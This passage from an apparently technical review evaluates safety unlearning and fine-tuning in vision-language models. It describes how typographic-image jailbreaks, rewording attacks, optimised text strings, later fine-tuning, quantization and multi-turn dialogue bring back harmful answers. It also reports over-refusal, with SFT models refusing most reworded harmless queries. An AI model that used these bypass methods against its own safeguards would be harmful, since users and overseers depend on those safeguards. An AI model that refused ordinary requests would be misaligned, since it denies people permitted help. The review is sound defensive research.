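Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that SFT forces the model towards a target reply far from what it would normally write, so it memorises the training prompts and fails on new ones. They think the harm term of the unlearning loss makes this shift easier by first moving the model away from its usual answer without requiring a particular replacement. They also expect unlearning to help after an attack has got the model to begin a harmful answer. An SFT model tends to continue from its own harmful words, a problem they call context contamination, while an unlearned model can stop and refuse. They give one pair of replies as an example, in which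 the SFT model gives instructions and the unlearned model starts to comply and then refuses.

The SFT model is a weak baseline, however. According to the volunteers, it still gave harmful answers to 31% of FigStep requests, even though it was trained on them. Memorising the training prompts can't explain this failure, since a model that had memorised one fixed refusal for 500 very similar images should refuse nearly all of them. The training run may have been too short or had unsuitable settings. The study lists its training settings for unlearning but not separately for SFT.

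The study also has no results for textual SFT, although its appendix lists it among the versions the volunteers rated. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used textual SFT to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless typed questions. The trained model gave safe responses to 96% of the requests from both mini JailBreakV and FigStep, and its MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 29.8 to 30.6. So on these tests, text-only training could protect the model without gradient ascent.

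Hu and colleagues also reran textual unlearning with the same three loss weights, but they used different training data and replaced the fixed refusal with a safe reply to each harmful question, written by another language model. The unlearned model gave safe responses to 95% of the JailBreakV requests and 99.8% of the FigStep requests. But it scored zero on MM-Vet and on both parts of MME, another general benchmark, because it kept repeating itself. Because the data and replies differed, this result doesn't contradict the original scores, but it does show that the three weights alone don't protect utility. A variant based on negative preference optimization was about as safe on JailBreakV and scored 26.7 on MM-Vet.

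### The language model as a shared bottleneck

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the transfer from text to images to the language model, which they call the information bottleneck because every input has to pass through it. They expect unlearning to transfer to video and sound in the same way, but didn't test either.

This argument is incomplete. The bottleneck existed before unlearning too, yet many VLMs that refuse typed requests answer the same requests in images. Chakraborty and colleagues would reply that ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful prompts, while unlearning makes the harmful answers themselves less likely, whatever the prompt. But the harm term lowers the probability of an answer given a typed request. Whether this effect carries over to images still depends on how similarly the language model represents typed requests and requests in images, which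 the study didn't measure.

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that in many image-text tests, the typed text already reveals the harm, so a model can refuse without using the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage. To measure it, they used a version of Llama Guard that accepts images to judge each request twice, first with its picture and then as text alone. For the plain requests in mini JailBreakV, it judged 65.4% unsafe with the picture, and 65.0% unsafe both with the picture and as text alone. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 89.6% and 86.1%.

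Leakage explains the mini JailBreakV results well, but the others less completely. Hu and colleagues also report heavy leakage in FigStep, where 54.4% of the requests were unsafe from the text alone. The usual FigStep attack has a harmless typed instruction, and their comparison of benchmarks lists its text as safe, so they may have added the harmful question to the typed text. They didn't test Jailbreak in Pieces. Its typed instructions don't name the object, but they can still reveal the intent. In one of the study's examples, the user asks how to get the pictured objects onto a plane without being detected.

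To remove the leak, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, which pairs 2,241 pictures with typed questions that are risky only in combination with the picture. GPT-4o graded the responses, and both refusals and adequate warnings counted as safe.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: safe responses (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B: safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Textual SFT | 14.0 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal SFT | 21.3 | 78.4 |
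| Textual preference training | 14.0 | – |
| Multimodal preference training | 27.0 | – |

The preference-training rows make the best comparison because both versions used the same 30,000 examples, and the textual version left out the pictures. On LLaVA, including the pictures raised the share of safe responses from 14% to 27%. This comparison controls for the source of the data much better than the 2024 study does, but it can't completely separate modality from coverage, since removing the picture from an example may also remove the harm.

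On Qwen2-VL, textual SFT achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that multimodal SFT did, so text training can carry over to pictures even when the typed question looks harmless. The difference between the models fits the idea that transfer depends on how well the language model understands what is in the picture, since the original Qwen2-VL scored far higher on MM-Vet than the other model (53.8 against 29.8). Two models aren't enough to establish that, and Hu and colleagues don't report a VLSBench score for textual unlearning with gradient ascent.

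One weakness of VLSBench is that it may include requests that a reasonable assistant would answer. GPT-4o rewrote and filtered the questions and judged the responses, yet it rated only 21% of its own responses safe.

### Other models and untested risks

Chakraborty and colleagues list model size, the need for open weights, the use of compressed models and the absence of other media, such as voice, among the study's limits. An appendix adds results for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and for InstructBLIP-7B, which connects its image encoder differently. On Jailbreak in Pieces, textual unlearning cut the classifier ASR from 65.97% to 2.78% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 31.02% to 4.66% for InstructBLIP-7B. These results make it less likely that the transfer is specific to the two main models. The appendix gives no utility scores for either model, so the improvement could have come with a much larger loss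 of utility.

The 2024 textual unlearning study didn't test optimised image noise. This noise is a particular worry for the bottleneck argument because an attacker can adjust it until the language model receives vectors unlike those of any typed request in the forget set.

The most important omission from the study's stated limits may be needless refusal. PKU-SafeRLHF contains many requests for instructions, while TruthfulQA consists of factual questions. Textual unlearning could therefore have taught the models to refuse requests for instructions in general. Such a model would do well on Jailbreak in Pieces, and VQA-v2's short questions about photographs wouldn't reveal the problem. An evaluator could check for it by following SafeEraser and pairing the typed instructions from Jailbreak in Pieces with pictures of harmless objects, such as a birdhouse or a loaf of bread. If the unlearned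 model also refused to explain how to make those, much of the fall from 75.69% to 7.52% could be due to the wording of the instructions.

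## Testing the unlearned model with attacks it was not trained on

An attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed test set is an average over the attacks the evaluator chose, but an attacker can keep trying styles until one works. Suppose a test uses eleven styles of attack in equal numbers. If ten never succeed and the eleventh succeeds on 66% of requests, the ASR is 6%, but an attacker who discovers the eleventh style will succeed on 66% of requests. If the evaluator had left that style out, the measured ASR would have been zero.

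A low attack success rate can also become outdated. Developers choose training data and settings with well-known test sets in mind, so a good score on those sets gradually becomes weaker evidence. After release, people fine-tune the model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, which can change the rate. An evaluator can keep some attack styles out of both training and the choice of settings, and repeat the tests on the version that people will use.

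### From text to images and back

Balaji and colleagues measured cross-modal transfer, or how far unlearning with one kind of input lowers ASR for attacks through the other. Their three models connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the usual small connecting network, InstructBLIP-7B first compresses every image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS-9B feeds in image information through extra attention layers spread across the language model.

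For textual unlearning, they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and attacked with FigStep's 500 typographic images. For multimodal unlearning, they trained on 1,500 items from JailBreakV-28K and attacked with 72 typed questions of their own, which cover 12 harmful topics in six styles, from blunt requests to academic questions and fiction. These are the classifier ASRs, as percentages:

| Model | FigStep, original | FigStep, after textual unlearning | Typed questions, original | Typed questions, after multimodal unlearning |
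|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.8 | 0.4 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 12.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 9.7 |

The LLaVA and InstructBLIP results on FigStep support the 2024 finding that textual unlearning can protect against image attacks. The IDEFICS result doesn't support it, because the classifier flagged almost none of that model's answers even before unlearning. On the typed questions, flagged answers fell from 26 to 10 out of 72 for LLaVA, from 11 to 2 for InstructBLIP and from 23 to 7 for IDEFICS.

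Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better from text to images than from images to text. Part of that difference could come from the tests. FigStep repeats one format 500 times, while the typed questions vary. Some of the typed questions are also not clearly harmful, such as one about the materials needed for controlled demolition in mining, so a model that answers them may be behaving well. The study calls training on JailBreakV-28K "visual", but most items in that dataset carry the harmful request in a typed jailbreak. The models had therefore already trained on a lot of harmful text, and transfer from pictures alone could be weaker than the study measured.

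The results also vary from run to run. Balaji and colleagues repeated the multimodal unlearning as part of another experiment, apparently with the same settings. The second time, the ASR on typed questions was 16.7% for LLaVA, 2.8% for InstructBLIP and 1.4% for IDEFICS. IDEFICS went from 7 flagged answers to 1, which moved it from behind InstructBLIP to ahead of it. They attribute the differences between models to how tightly each design binds images to text, but that explanation depends on a stable ranking, and comparing three models that also differ in their image encoders and training can't isolate the effect of that binding. An evaluator should unlearn each model at least three times with different random seeds before ranking them.

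The other experiment compared the effects of training different parts of the model. Training only the image encoder or only the connecting module did not lower ASR on the typed questions in any model. From this, Balaji and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour resides in the language model. For LLaVA, though, the result was inevitable because a request without a picture never passes through either part. Its ASR was 36.1% before and after training.

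Training the connecting module together with the language model gave mixed results. On typed questions, it left LLaVA at 11.1%, somewhat better than training the language model alone, but IDEFICS at 18.1%, which was much worse. On InstructBLIP, it raised classifier ASR from 26.9% to 42.0% even against the JailBreakV attacks used in training, whereas training the language model alone cut that rate to 0.1%. The study describes the two approaches as identical for InstructBLIP, but its figures contradict this.

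### Two typographic tests that disagree

Balaji and colleagues then attacked the text-unlearned models with new typographic images on the same topics as the forget set. They wanted more variety than FigStep offers, so they used eleven styles, including direct questions, role play, fiction and foreign languages.

| Text-unlearned model | FigStep: classifier ASR (%) | New images: classifier ASR (%) | New images: target-string ASR (%) |
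|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.4 | 16.3 | 69.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.0 | 19.2 | 57.7 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.0 | 39.4 | 64.4 |

The study reports 90 new images, but five of the six rates for these images don't match a whole number of successes out of 90. The classifier rates match 17, 20 and 41 successes out of 104, and all but one of the other rates on this test also fit 104. The appendix describes the eleven styles but doesn't give the number of images in each, so it can't be used to check the total. The main result doesn't depend on which total is correct. With 104 images, the 95% interval for LLaVA's rate runs from about 11% to 25%, far above its rate on FigStep.

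FigStep's 500 items all share one layout and one harmless typed instruction, so a model that has learned to refuse that instruction passes every item. Textual unlearning could easily teach this refusal, since PKU-SafeRLHF contains many requests for instructions. The new images use eleven kinds of prompt, so learning to refuse one may not help with the others.

Another possibility is that some models can't do the FigStep task, as the original IDEFICS's results on it suggested. That model may find a question written plainly in a picture easier than working out how FigStep's typed instruction applies to the image. If so, IDEFICS's zero on FigStep was not evidence of safety, and the 39.4% is the first valid measurement of how it responds to harmful writing.

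Balaji and colleagues make the stronger claim that attackers recover up to 58–69% of the harmful behaviours that unlearning had suppressed. That range comes from target-string ASR, so it may include a lot of degenerate output. The classifier rates are 16% to 39%, but these may be too low, since in the human check Llama Guard missed most of the harmful answers from unlearned models.

"Recover" is also the wrong word, because it implies that unlearning lowered the ASR on the new images and that the ASR then rose again. The study has no results for the original models on these images, so we can't tell whether unlearning lowered it at all. The unlearned IDEFICS's ASR of 40% could be the same as the original model's, or half of an original 80%, and neither would be a recovery. The results do show that a near-zero ASR on one typographic set doesn't guarantee a low ASR on another.

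To find the cause, an evaluator could put the same requests into the FigStep layout and the new styles, then test the original and unlearned models on all of them. Harmless requests in the same formats would show whether each model can do the task.

### How CrossInf chooses what to train

Balaji and colleagues propose a remedy, CrossInf, which trains only the parts of the language model that seem to matter most for the other kind of input. To improve protection against typed attacks while unlearning with image-text data, for example, it works as follows:

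1. Divide the language model into blocks. A block is one module in one layer, such as the part of layer 15 that computes the queries for attention.
2. Take a sample of the image-text forget set and a small sample of harmful typed requests. The experiments used 100 and 50 examples.
3. For every example and every block, calculate the gradients for the block's two adapter matrices and record only their sizes. This reduces each example to two numbers per block.
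4. Use those numbers to estimate how strongly training on each forget example would affect each typed example through that block.
5. Add up the estimates, ignoring their signs, to get the block's score.
6. Run the usual three-term unlearning on the highest-scoring blocks and freeze the rest.

Step 4 uses an influence function, a standard tool for estimating how one training example changes a model's result on another. For each block, the estimates form a matrix:

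I = −G_typed × C⁻¹ × G_forgetᵀ, where C = (1/n) × G_forgetᵀ × G_forget + λ × identity

G_forget and G_typed have one row per example and two columns of gradient sizes. n is the number of forget examples, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With 100 and 50 examples, the matrix I has 5,000 entries. The score is the sum of their absolute values.

CrossInf never trains on the typed sample, so the forget set stays in one form, but the developer still has to collect some examples in the other form. Scoring the blocks took 75 to 108 seconds and added 4% to 9% to the training time.

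The score measures a block's sensitivity, but not whether training it would help. Gradients of +3 and −3 have the same size, and the last step of the scoring also drops the signs. A block where unlearning on images would make typed attacks more successful could therefore score as highly as one where it would make them less successful. The study doesn't compare CrossInf with training the same number of randomly chosen blocks, a comparison that would show whether the scores add anything beyond training fewer parameters.

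On the typed questions, CrossInf cut classifier ASR from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA, from 2.8% to zero for InstructBLIP and from 9.7% to zero for IDEFICS. LLaVA's drop from 10 flagged answers to 1 is unlikely to be sampling error. InstructBLIP's drop was only two answers. IDEFICS's drop was seven, but the second run of ordinary unlearning left only one flagged answer, so chance variation between runs could explain most of the difference.

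LLaVA's target-string ASR on the same questions rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. Balaji and colleagues again attribute this to degenerate replies. But in one reply they print, the model gave harmful details in response to a request framed as fiction. Llama Guard marked the reply safe, but all three annotators marked it unsafe.

CrossInf also reduced classifier ASR on the new typographic images to zero for all three models. Target-string ASR fell to 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS. Nearly half of LLaVA's answers still contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier did not flag them, so someone should read them before calling the model safe. The researchers also chose the number of trained blocks for each model from its results on these same images, so the images were no longer an unseen test. A fair test of CrossInf would fix the number of blocks first and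 then use a third typographic set.

### What rewording does to fine-tuned and unlearned models

*Safety Mirage* tests a different attack, which keeps the picture and the meaning of the request but changes the wording. Chen and colleagues used it mainly to study supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT). The VLGuard training data link certain harmless words with refusals and others with normal answers, and a model can learn those links instead of how to recognise harm.

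LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of nearly zero on VLGuard's unsafe queries after SFT. One small rewording of each query raised it to 29%. With many rewordings, counting a query as a success if any version worked, the ASR approached 90%. Paraphrases that didn't exploit the learned link had little effect, so extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. (A separate breakdown of the responses gives 24.7% for a single rewording. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but different paraphrases could account for it.)

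The same weakness also makes the SFT model refuse harmless queries. After one rewording, it refused about 92% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then compared SFT with two unlearning methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection (RMU). They tried two versions of SFT, one that mixes the safety data into the model's ordinary training and one that adds it afterwards. In the table, the reworded ASR allows three attempts per query and the reworded refusal rate allows one.

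| Model and training | ASR, original wording (%) | ASR, reworded (%) | Needless refusals, original wording (%) | Needless refusals, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, original | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SFT, mixed | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| SFT, added afterwards | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |
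| **LLaVA-1.5-13B**, original | 68.10 | 91.86 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| SFT, mixed | 0.45 | 57.01 | 4.84 | 92.63 |
| SFT, added afterwards | 1.58 | 69.23 | 2.69 | 76.08 |
| NPO | 1.89 | 11.70 | 2.33 | 10.65 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 8.96 | 1.61 | 9.36 |

According to the paper's summary, unlearning reduces ASR by up to 60.27% and needless refusals by over 84.20%. Both figures are percentage-point differences between SFT and RMU on reworded queries, but they come from different comparisons. The ASR figure (69.23 − 8.96) compares RMU with SFT added afterwards on the 13B model, while the refusal figure (91.76 − 7.56) compares RMU with mixed SFT on the 7B model. On the 7B model, ASR was 45 points lower with RMU than with mixed SFT and 37 points lower than with SFT added afterwards.

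These differences are still large, and an evaluator who tested only the original wording would have ranked the methods in the opposite order. But the rewordings exploit a weakness of SFT in particular, and the study did not test NPO or RMU for an equivalent weakness. The comparison therefore shows that unlearning avoids one shortcut, but not whether it creates others. The curve over many rewordings covers only the SFT model. For RMU, the ASR rose from 5.1% with one rewording to 10.2% with three, and could be considerably higher with twenty.

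The methods differed much less under a more general attack. Chen and colleagues optimised a string of text against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and added it to VLGuard's unsafe queries. With three attempts, the ASR was 5.5% and 4.1% for the two versions of SFT, 3.9% for NPO and 2.3% for RMU. The gap between NPO and the better version of SFT is about one of the 442 queries. This was a transfer test, and an attacker with access to the unlearned weights could optimise the string against those instead. On 50 FigStep items, rewording raised the ASR from 0% to 20% for mixed SFT and from 4% to 10% for RMU, which left the two methods five items apart.

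Another problem is that the refusal rate does not count irrelevant answers. The RMU model mostly gives such answers to VLGuard's harmful queries instead of refusing them, so its low rate of needless refusals is unsurprising. It may also have given irrelevant answers to some of the reworded harmless queries. RMU lost only about 1.5 points of accuracy on VQA-v2, so it still answers ordinary questions about pictures, but those questions were not reworded. The results do not include the share of reworded harmless queries that each model answered properly.

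The results on SPA-VL, which none of these models was trained on, are in some ways more useful because they don't depend on rewording. With the original wording, mixed SFT had a slightly lower ASR than RMU on the 7B model (14.3% against 17.7%), but it refused 68.7% of harmless queries, compared with 18.1% for RMU and 14.7% for the original model.

### Later training, compression and longer conversations

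A safe model may become unsafe when people train it further. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 13 unlearning methods to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. They then tried to bring the faces back with hints in the prompt, and with further training on either pictures like those in the forget set or different but related data. Many of the methods were vulnerable, and Lin and colleagues conclude that current approaches often hide knowledge instead of removing it.

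The evidence from further training is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues used the original model's replies as the correct answers. Training on pictures of a forgotten person can therefore teach the name again, and a model that had never known the person would learn it too. Comparing how quickly the two models learn the name would be more useful. If the unlearned model learned it faster, that would suggest it had retained some knowledge of the person.

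Recovery through unrelated or harmless data is more revealing because the data don't contain the forgotten content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned text models tend to regain forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally would not happen in a model retrained without that content. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If unlearning leaves knowledge in place but makes it less likely to surface, text on a related topic can strengthen it again, even if that text includes none of the deleted examples. The theory covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, so it may not apply to harmful knowledge from pretraining.

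Unlearning methods differ in which attacks they resist. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge from a text model. NPO and its relatives generally held up better against further training on part of the forget set, while RMU and its relatives held up better against training on unrelated tasks. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with resistance to training on the forget set. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model on their own data therefore needs a different test from one who fears deliberate relearning.

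Compression can weaken unlearning without any training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. If the available values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding puts it at 0.5, just as it would have done with the original weight. Changes small enough to preserve a model's utility are the most likely to be lost this way. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) notes that quantization harms forgetting more than utility, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit versions generally retained more of the unlearned material than 8-bit ones. The loss isn't inevitable, since the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept its effect after 4-bit quantization on two text benchmarks.

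This matters even for the VLM studies that already used 4-bit models. Balaji and colleagues compressed the original weights before training adapters on top, so the compression did not round off the changes from unlearning. If a developer merges the adapters into the model and compresses the result, the ASR measured earlier may no longer hold.

Unlearning can fail over several turns of dialogue even if the model is not changed further. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many text models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO answered more hazardous biology questions correctly after a dialogue than when asked directly. Models unlearned with RMU were comparatively stable.

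Developers can train for durability, for example by simulating later fine-tuning during unlearning. But *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out that a model should also remain able to learn new tasks. A method that makes weights hard to change could protect the unlearning but make the model useless to anyone who wants to adapt it.

Most of this work concerns facts, faces or hazardous knowledge, and much of it uses text models. None of it measures how far the ASR of a safety-unlearned VLM would rise. To measure that, an evaluator can start with three models (the original, one after SFT and one after unlearning), fine-tune a copy of each on the same harmless image questions, compress another copy of each, and then run the same attacks on all nine models. The comparison needs the original model because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. If the same modification raises the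 ASR of both the SFT model and the unlearned model from 5% to 30%, unlearning is no more durable than SFT, the simpler method.

### Removal or suppression

Researchers disagree about whether any of this deserves the name "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the term for removing the influence of particular training data. If D is the training data and F the part to forget, their condition is:

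distance(unlearned model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

The distance can be between the two models' weights or between their behaviour, and τ is the largest distance the researcher will accept. Training is partly random, so the comparison is between the distributions of models that each procedure would produce.

Under this definition, most safety unlearning does not count as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because these methods make certain outputs less likely. RMU is obfuscation, because it scrambles the model's internal response to certain inputs. Training a model to refuse is a form of alignment. The three-term loss combines suppression with refusal training.

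Their strongest reason for separating these aims is that "forget harmful behaviour" does not specify a set of data. Someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also the general chemistry behind them, and reasonable developers will decide differently. D may also contain no F to leave out, as when researchers built forget sets from LLaVA's own replies.

Many researchers use the word "unlearning" more broadly, for reasons Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often need only to keep a model from giving dangerous answers, and retraining a large model for comparison can be too expensive. A retrained model might also be unsafe, since it could have learned the same dangerous facts from other documents. Yoon and colleagues reply that these are good reasons to pursue a different goal, but that researchers who do so should state that goal. They consider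 labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" a reasonable compromise if each has its own standard of evidence.

This disagreement affects how to read the VLM results. *Safety Mirage* describes unlearning as directly removing harmful knowledge, but its safety tests measure only what the models answer. The RMU model's irrelevant replies could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but can't retrieve it from those inputs. Balaji and colleagues interpret their results as suppression. They compared the activations of the original and text-unlearned LLaVA using a similarity index that equals 1 when nothing has changed. For image inputs, the index was 0.95, while target-string ASR on FigStep fell from 86% to 1%. This suggests that unlearning mostly changed the final choice between answering and refusing, although such a general index could miss a small but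 important change.

ASR is better evidence against removal than for it. If a new attack gets a correct and detailed harmful answer that the prompt didn't supply, the model can still produce that answer. A low ASR has many possible causes, including removal, refusal, irrelevant answers, degenerate output and failure to read the image. Testing more attacks narrows the range of inputs that might still work, but it can't distinguish between those causes. A successful attack also doesn't show that the influence of a particular forget set remains, because the model may have learned the same thing from other data.

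Whether suppression is enough depends on who controls the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can accept suppression if it withstands new attacks, and can add filters around the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune or compress them, so a low ASR on the released version is weak evidence of how safe the modified versions will be.

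## Weighing safety gains against lost utility

After testing, a developer usually has several versions of the model to choose from: the original, one after supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT), and a few after unlearning with different settings. The version with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) is often not the most useful one. Before seeing the results, the developer should write down a rule for how much utility to give up for a lower ASR.

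### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A developer can discard any dominated version without deciding how much safety is worth. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier.

Finding the frontier doesn't require weighting safety against utility, so people who disagree about the value of safety can still agree on it. But the frontier can include very bad models. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a small text model, GPT-2 Medium. Leakage measures how much of the unwanted material the model still outputs, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it should have kept. Lower is better for both.

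| Method on the frontier | Perplexity on retained text | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 79.1 | 38.1 |
| GraphSU | 3.27 | 46.8 |
| SELU | 1.29 | 92.9 |
| DPO | 1.24 | 99.9 |

DPO forgot almost nothing and GRU badly damaged the model, but both are on the Pareto frontier because no other method beat DPO on perplexity or GRU on leakage. Likewise, a vision-language model that refuses everything stays on the frontier unless another version also reaches an attack success rate of zero.

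The frontier also tends to grow with the number of tests, because a version that scores highest on any one test stays on it, even if its lead is only 0.2 points on VQA-v2. An evaluator should therefore treat differences within sampling error as ties.

### Utility floors and matched utility

A utility floor sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, for example a two-point drop in VQA-v2 accuracy and a one-point rise in needless refusals. The developer then picks the version with the lowest ASR among those that meet it. This rule is easy to explain and stops the developer from choosing a collapsed model. But the limit is partly arbitrary, and it may exclude a version that misses it by 0.1 points and is much safer than the one chosen.

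Testing several utility floors shows how much the choice of floor affects the comparison between methods. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* rejected models with a perplexity above 10, then tried limits from 5 to 50. GraphSU, the paper's own method, had the lowest leakage at every limit. GRU had the lowest leakage only when there was no limit.

Matched utility is better suited to comparing methods. The evaluator adjusts each method until all of them lose the same amount of utility, then compares their ASRs. Suppose method A loses 1 point of utility at one setting and has an ASR of 20%, while method B loses 3 points and has an ASR of 12%, so neither is better on both measures. If a stronger setting of A loses 5 points and has an ASR of 4%, a straight line between A's two settings gives an ASR of 12% at a loss of 3 points, the same as B. The two methods may therefore be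 equally good, with B only run at a stronger setting in the first comparison. Training A at an intermediate setting would test this, since the real curve may not be straight.

Methods matched on one utility measure can still differ on others. In tests by You and colleagues, representation misdirection (RMU) left LLaVA's MM-Vet score slightly above the original model's but ruined its answers to harmless requests structured like harmful ones. It is hard to match methods on more than one or two tests, but a utility floor can cover several at once.

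Testing one setting per method weakens any of these comparisons, because it measures only one point on each method's trade-off curve between safety and utility. Chew and colleagues found that five of eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in VLMs used the same training settings for every method. They plotted the loss on forgotten concepts against the loss on retained concepts for every setting they tried on LLaVA. Many settings damaged both kinds of concept about equally. The best settings of the strongest methods did much better, so a poorly chosen setting could make a good method look useless.

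### The block-selection sweep

Balaji and colleagues tested several settings of CrossInf, their method for unlearning only the most influential blocks of the language model. They trained 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the blocks on JailBreakV-28K, then attacked the model with their 72 typed questions. Training all the blocks is ordinary unlearning, which they ran a second time for another experiment.

| Model and blocks trained | Classifier ASR (%) | Target-string ASR (%) | VQA-v2 accuracy (%) |
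|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, original | 36.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 47.2 | 75.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 43.1 | 74.4 |
| All | 13.9 | 40.3 | 75.3 |
| All, second run | 16.7 | 44.4 | 75.1 |
| **IDEFICS-9B**, original | 31.9 | 100.0 | 23.7 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 43.1 | 32.0 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 27.8 | 24.4 |
| All | 9.7 | 31.9 | 11.5 |
| All, second run | 1.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |

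For IDEFICS, the choice looks easy if we leave out the second run. Training all the blocks cut visual accuracy from 23.7% to 11.5% and left a classifier ASR of 9.7%. Training 30% of them gave 31.7% accuracy and a classifier ASR of 0%, with a lower target-string ASR as well, so it dominates training all of them. It also dominates the 50% setting. It doesn't dominate the 10% setting, whose accuracy is 0.3 points higher.

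In the second run, training all the blocks gave an accuracy of 28.5%, a classifier ASR of 1.4% (one answer out of 72) and a target-string ASR of 4.2%. The 30% setting no longer dominates, because far more of its answers lack a refusal phrase. Balaji and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the way IDEFICS spreads image information through the language model, but the second run had no such drop. Two runs of the same method differed by 17 points, so one run per setting isn't enough to tell which setting is best.

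The rise in accuracy above the original 23.7% is also odd. VQA-v2 supplied both the retain set and the utility test, but the utility term only keeps the model close to the original on those questions, which gives no obvious reason for accuracy to improve. IDEFICS may have started to give short answers that match the reference answers more often, in which case part of the gain comes from answer format. An evaluator would need to read the answers to check this.

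For LLaVA, none of the four settings in the first set of runs dominates another. The 10% and 50% settings tie on classifier ASR, with one flagged answer each, but 44 answers from the 10% model lack a refusal phrase, compared with 31 from the 50% model. On JailBreakV attacks, the kind used in training, the 10% model answered without a refusal phrase 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the 50% model. Some of these answers may be gibberish. But Llama Guard missed 74% of the harmful answers from unlearned models in the human check, so the classifier tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally safe.

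The accuracies of the four settings differ by less than a point. If the developer treats them as equal, the 50% setting dominates the 10% and 30% settings, which leaves a choice between 50% and all blocks. The classifier flagged 1 answer at 50% and 10 with all blocks, while the phrase list counted 31 and 29. The classifier gap is much larger, so 50% is the reasonable choice unless people find that many of its unflagged answers are harmful.

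Balaji and colleagues suggest that training too many blocks dilutes the unlearning signal. LLaVA's results don't show this clearly. As the share of trained blocks increased, the number of flagged answers went from one to four, back to one, and then to ten.

### Choosing the setting on the test data

Balaji and colleagues say they used the best setting for each model, but they do not name a separate validation set. For the typed questions, they chose 50% for LLaVA and 30% for InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, and say they applied these settings to unlearning in both directions. For their typographic images, however, they highlight the setting with the lowest target-string ASR on those same images, which differs for every model.

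| Model | Ordinary unlearning (%) | Setting chosen for typed questions (%) | Setting chosen on these images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.7 | 63.5 | 13.5 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 64.4 | 22.1 | 3.8 |

These are target-string ASRs. With the settings chosen for the typed questions, the improvement on LLaVA shrinks from 22 points to 7, and InstructBLIP does worse than after ordinary unlearning. Only IDEFICS keeps most of its gain. The classifier ASR is zero in the last two columns, so it doesn't depend on the choice of settings.

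Choosing a setting on the test data lowers the reported ASR even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose four settings each have a true ASR of 5%, and the evaluator tests each on 72 requests. If the measurement errors are independent, the lowest of the four measured ASRs will average about 2.5%. Trying more settings or using fewer requests makes the bias larger.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in multimodal models, warns that its own scores may be optimistic. It saves several versions of each model, picks the one with the highest average of forgetting and utility, and reports those two scores on the same data used to pick it.

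Chew and colleagues chose settings using the training examples. This kept their test data untouched, but it could select a setting that makes the model memorise those examples. Using separate validation data avoids this problem and still keeps the test data untouched.

### How far unlearning metrics disagree

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied whether the standard metrics for data deletion agree on which method is best. They unlearned 36 versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using four methods, three datasets and three random seeds, and applied five metrics:

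- **Forget accuracy** is the share of forget-set questions the model still answers correctly.
- **Retain accuracy** is the same for the retain set.
- **Membership inference** measures how well an attacker can tell from the model's confidence whether an example was in its training data.
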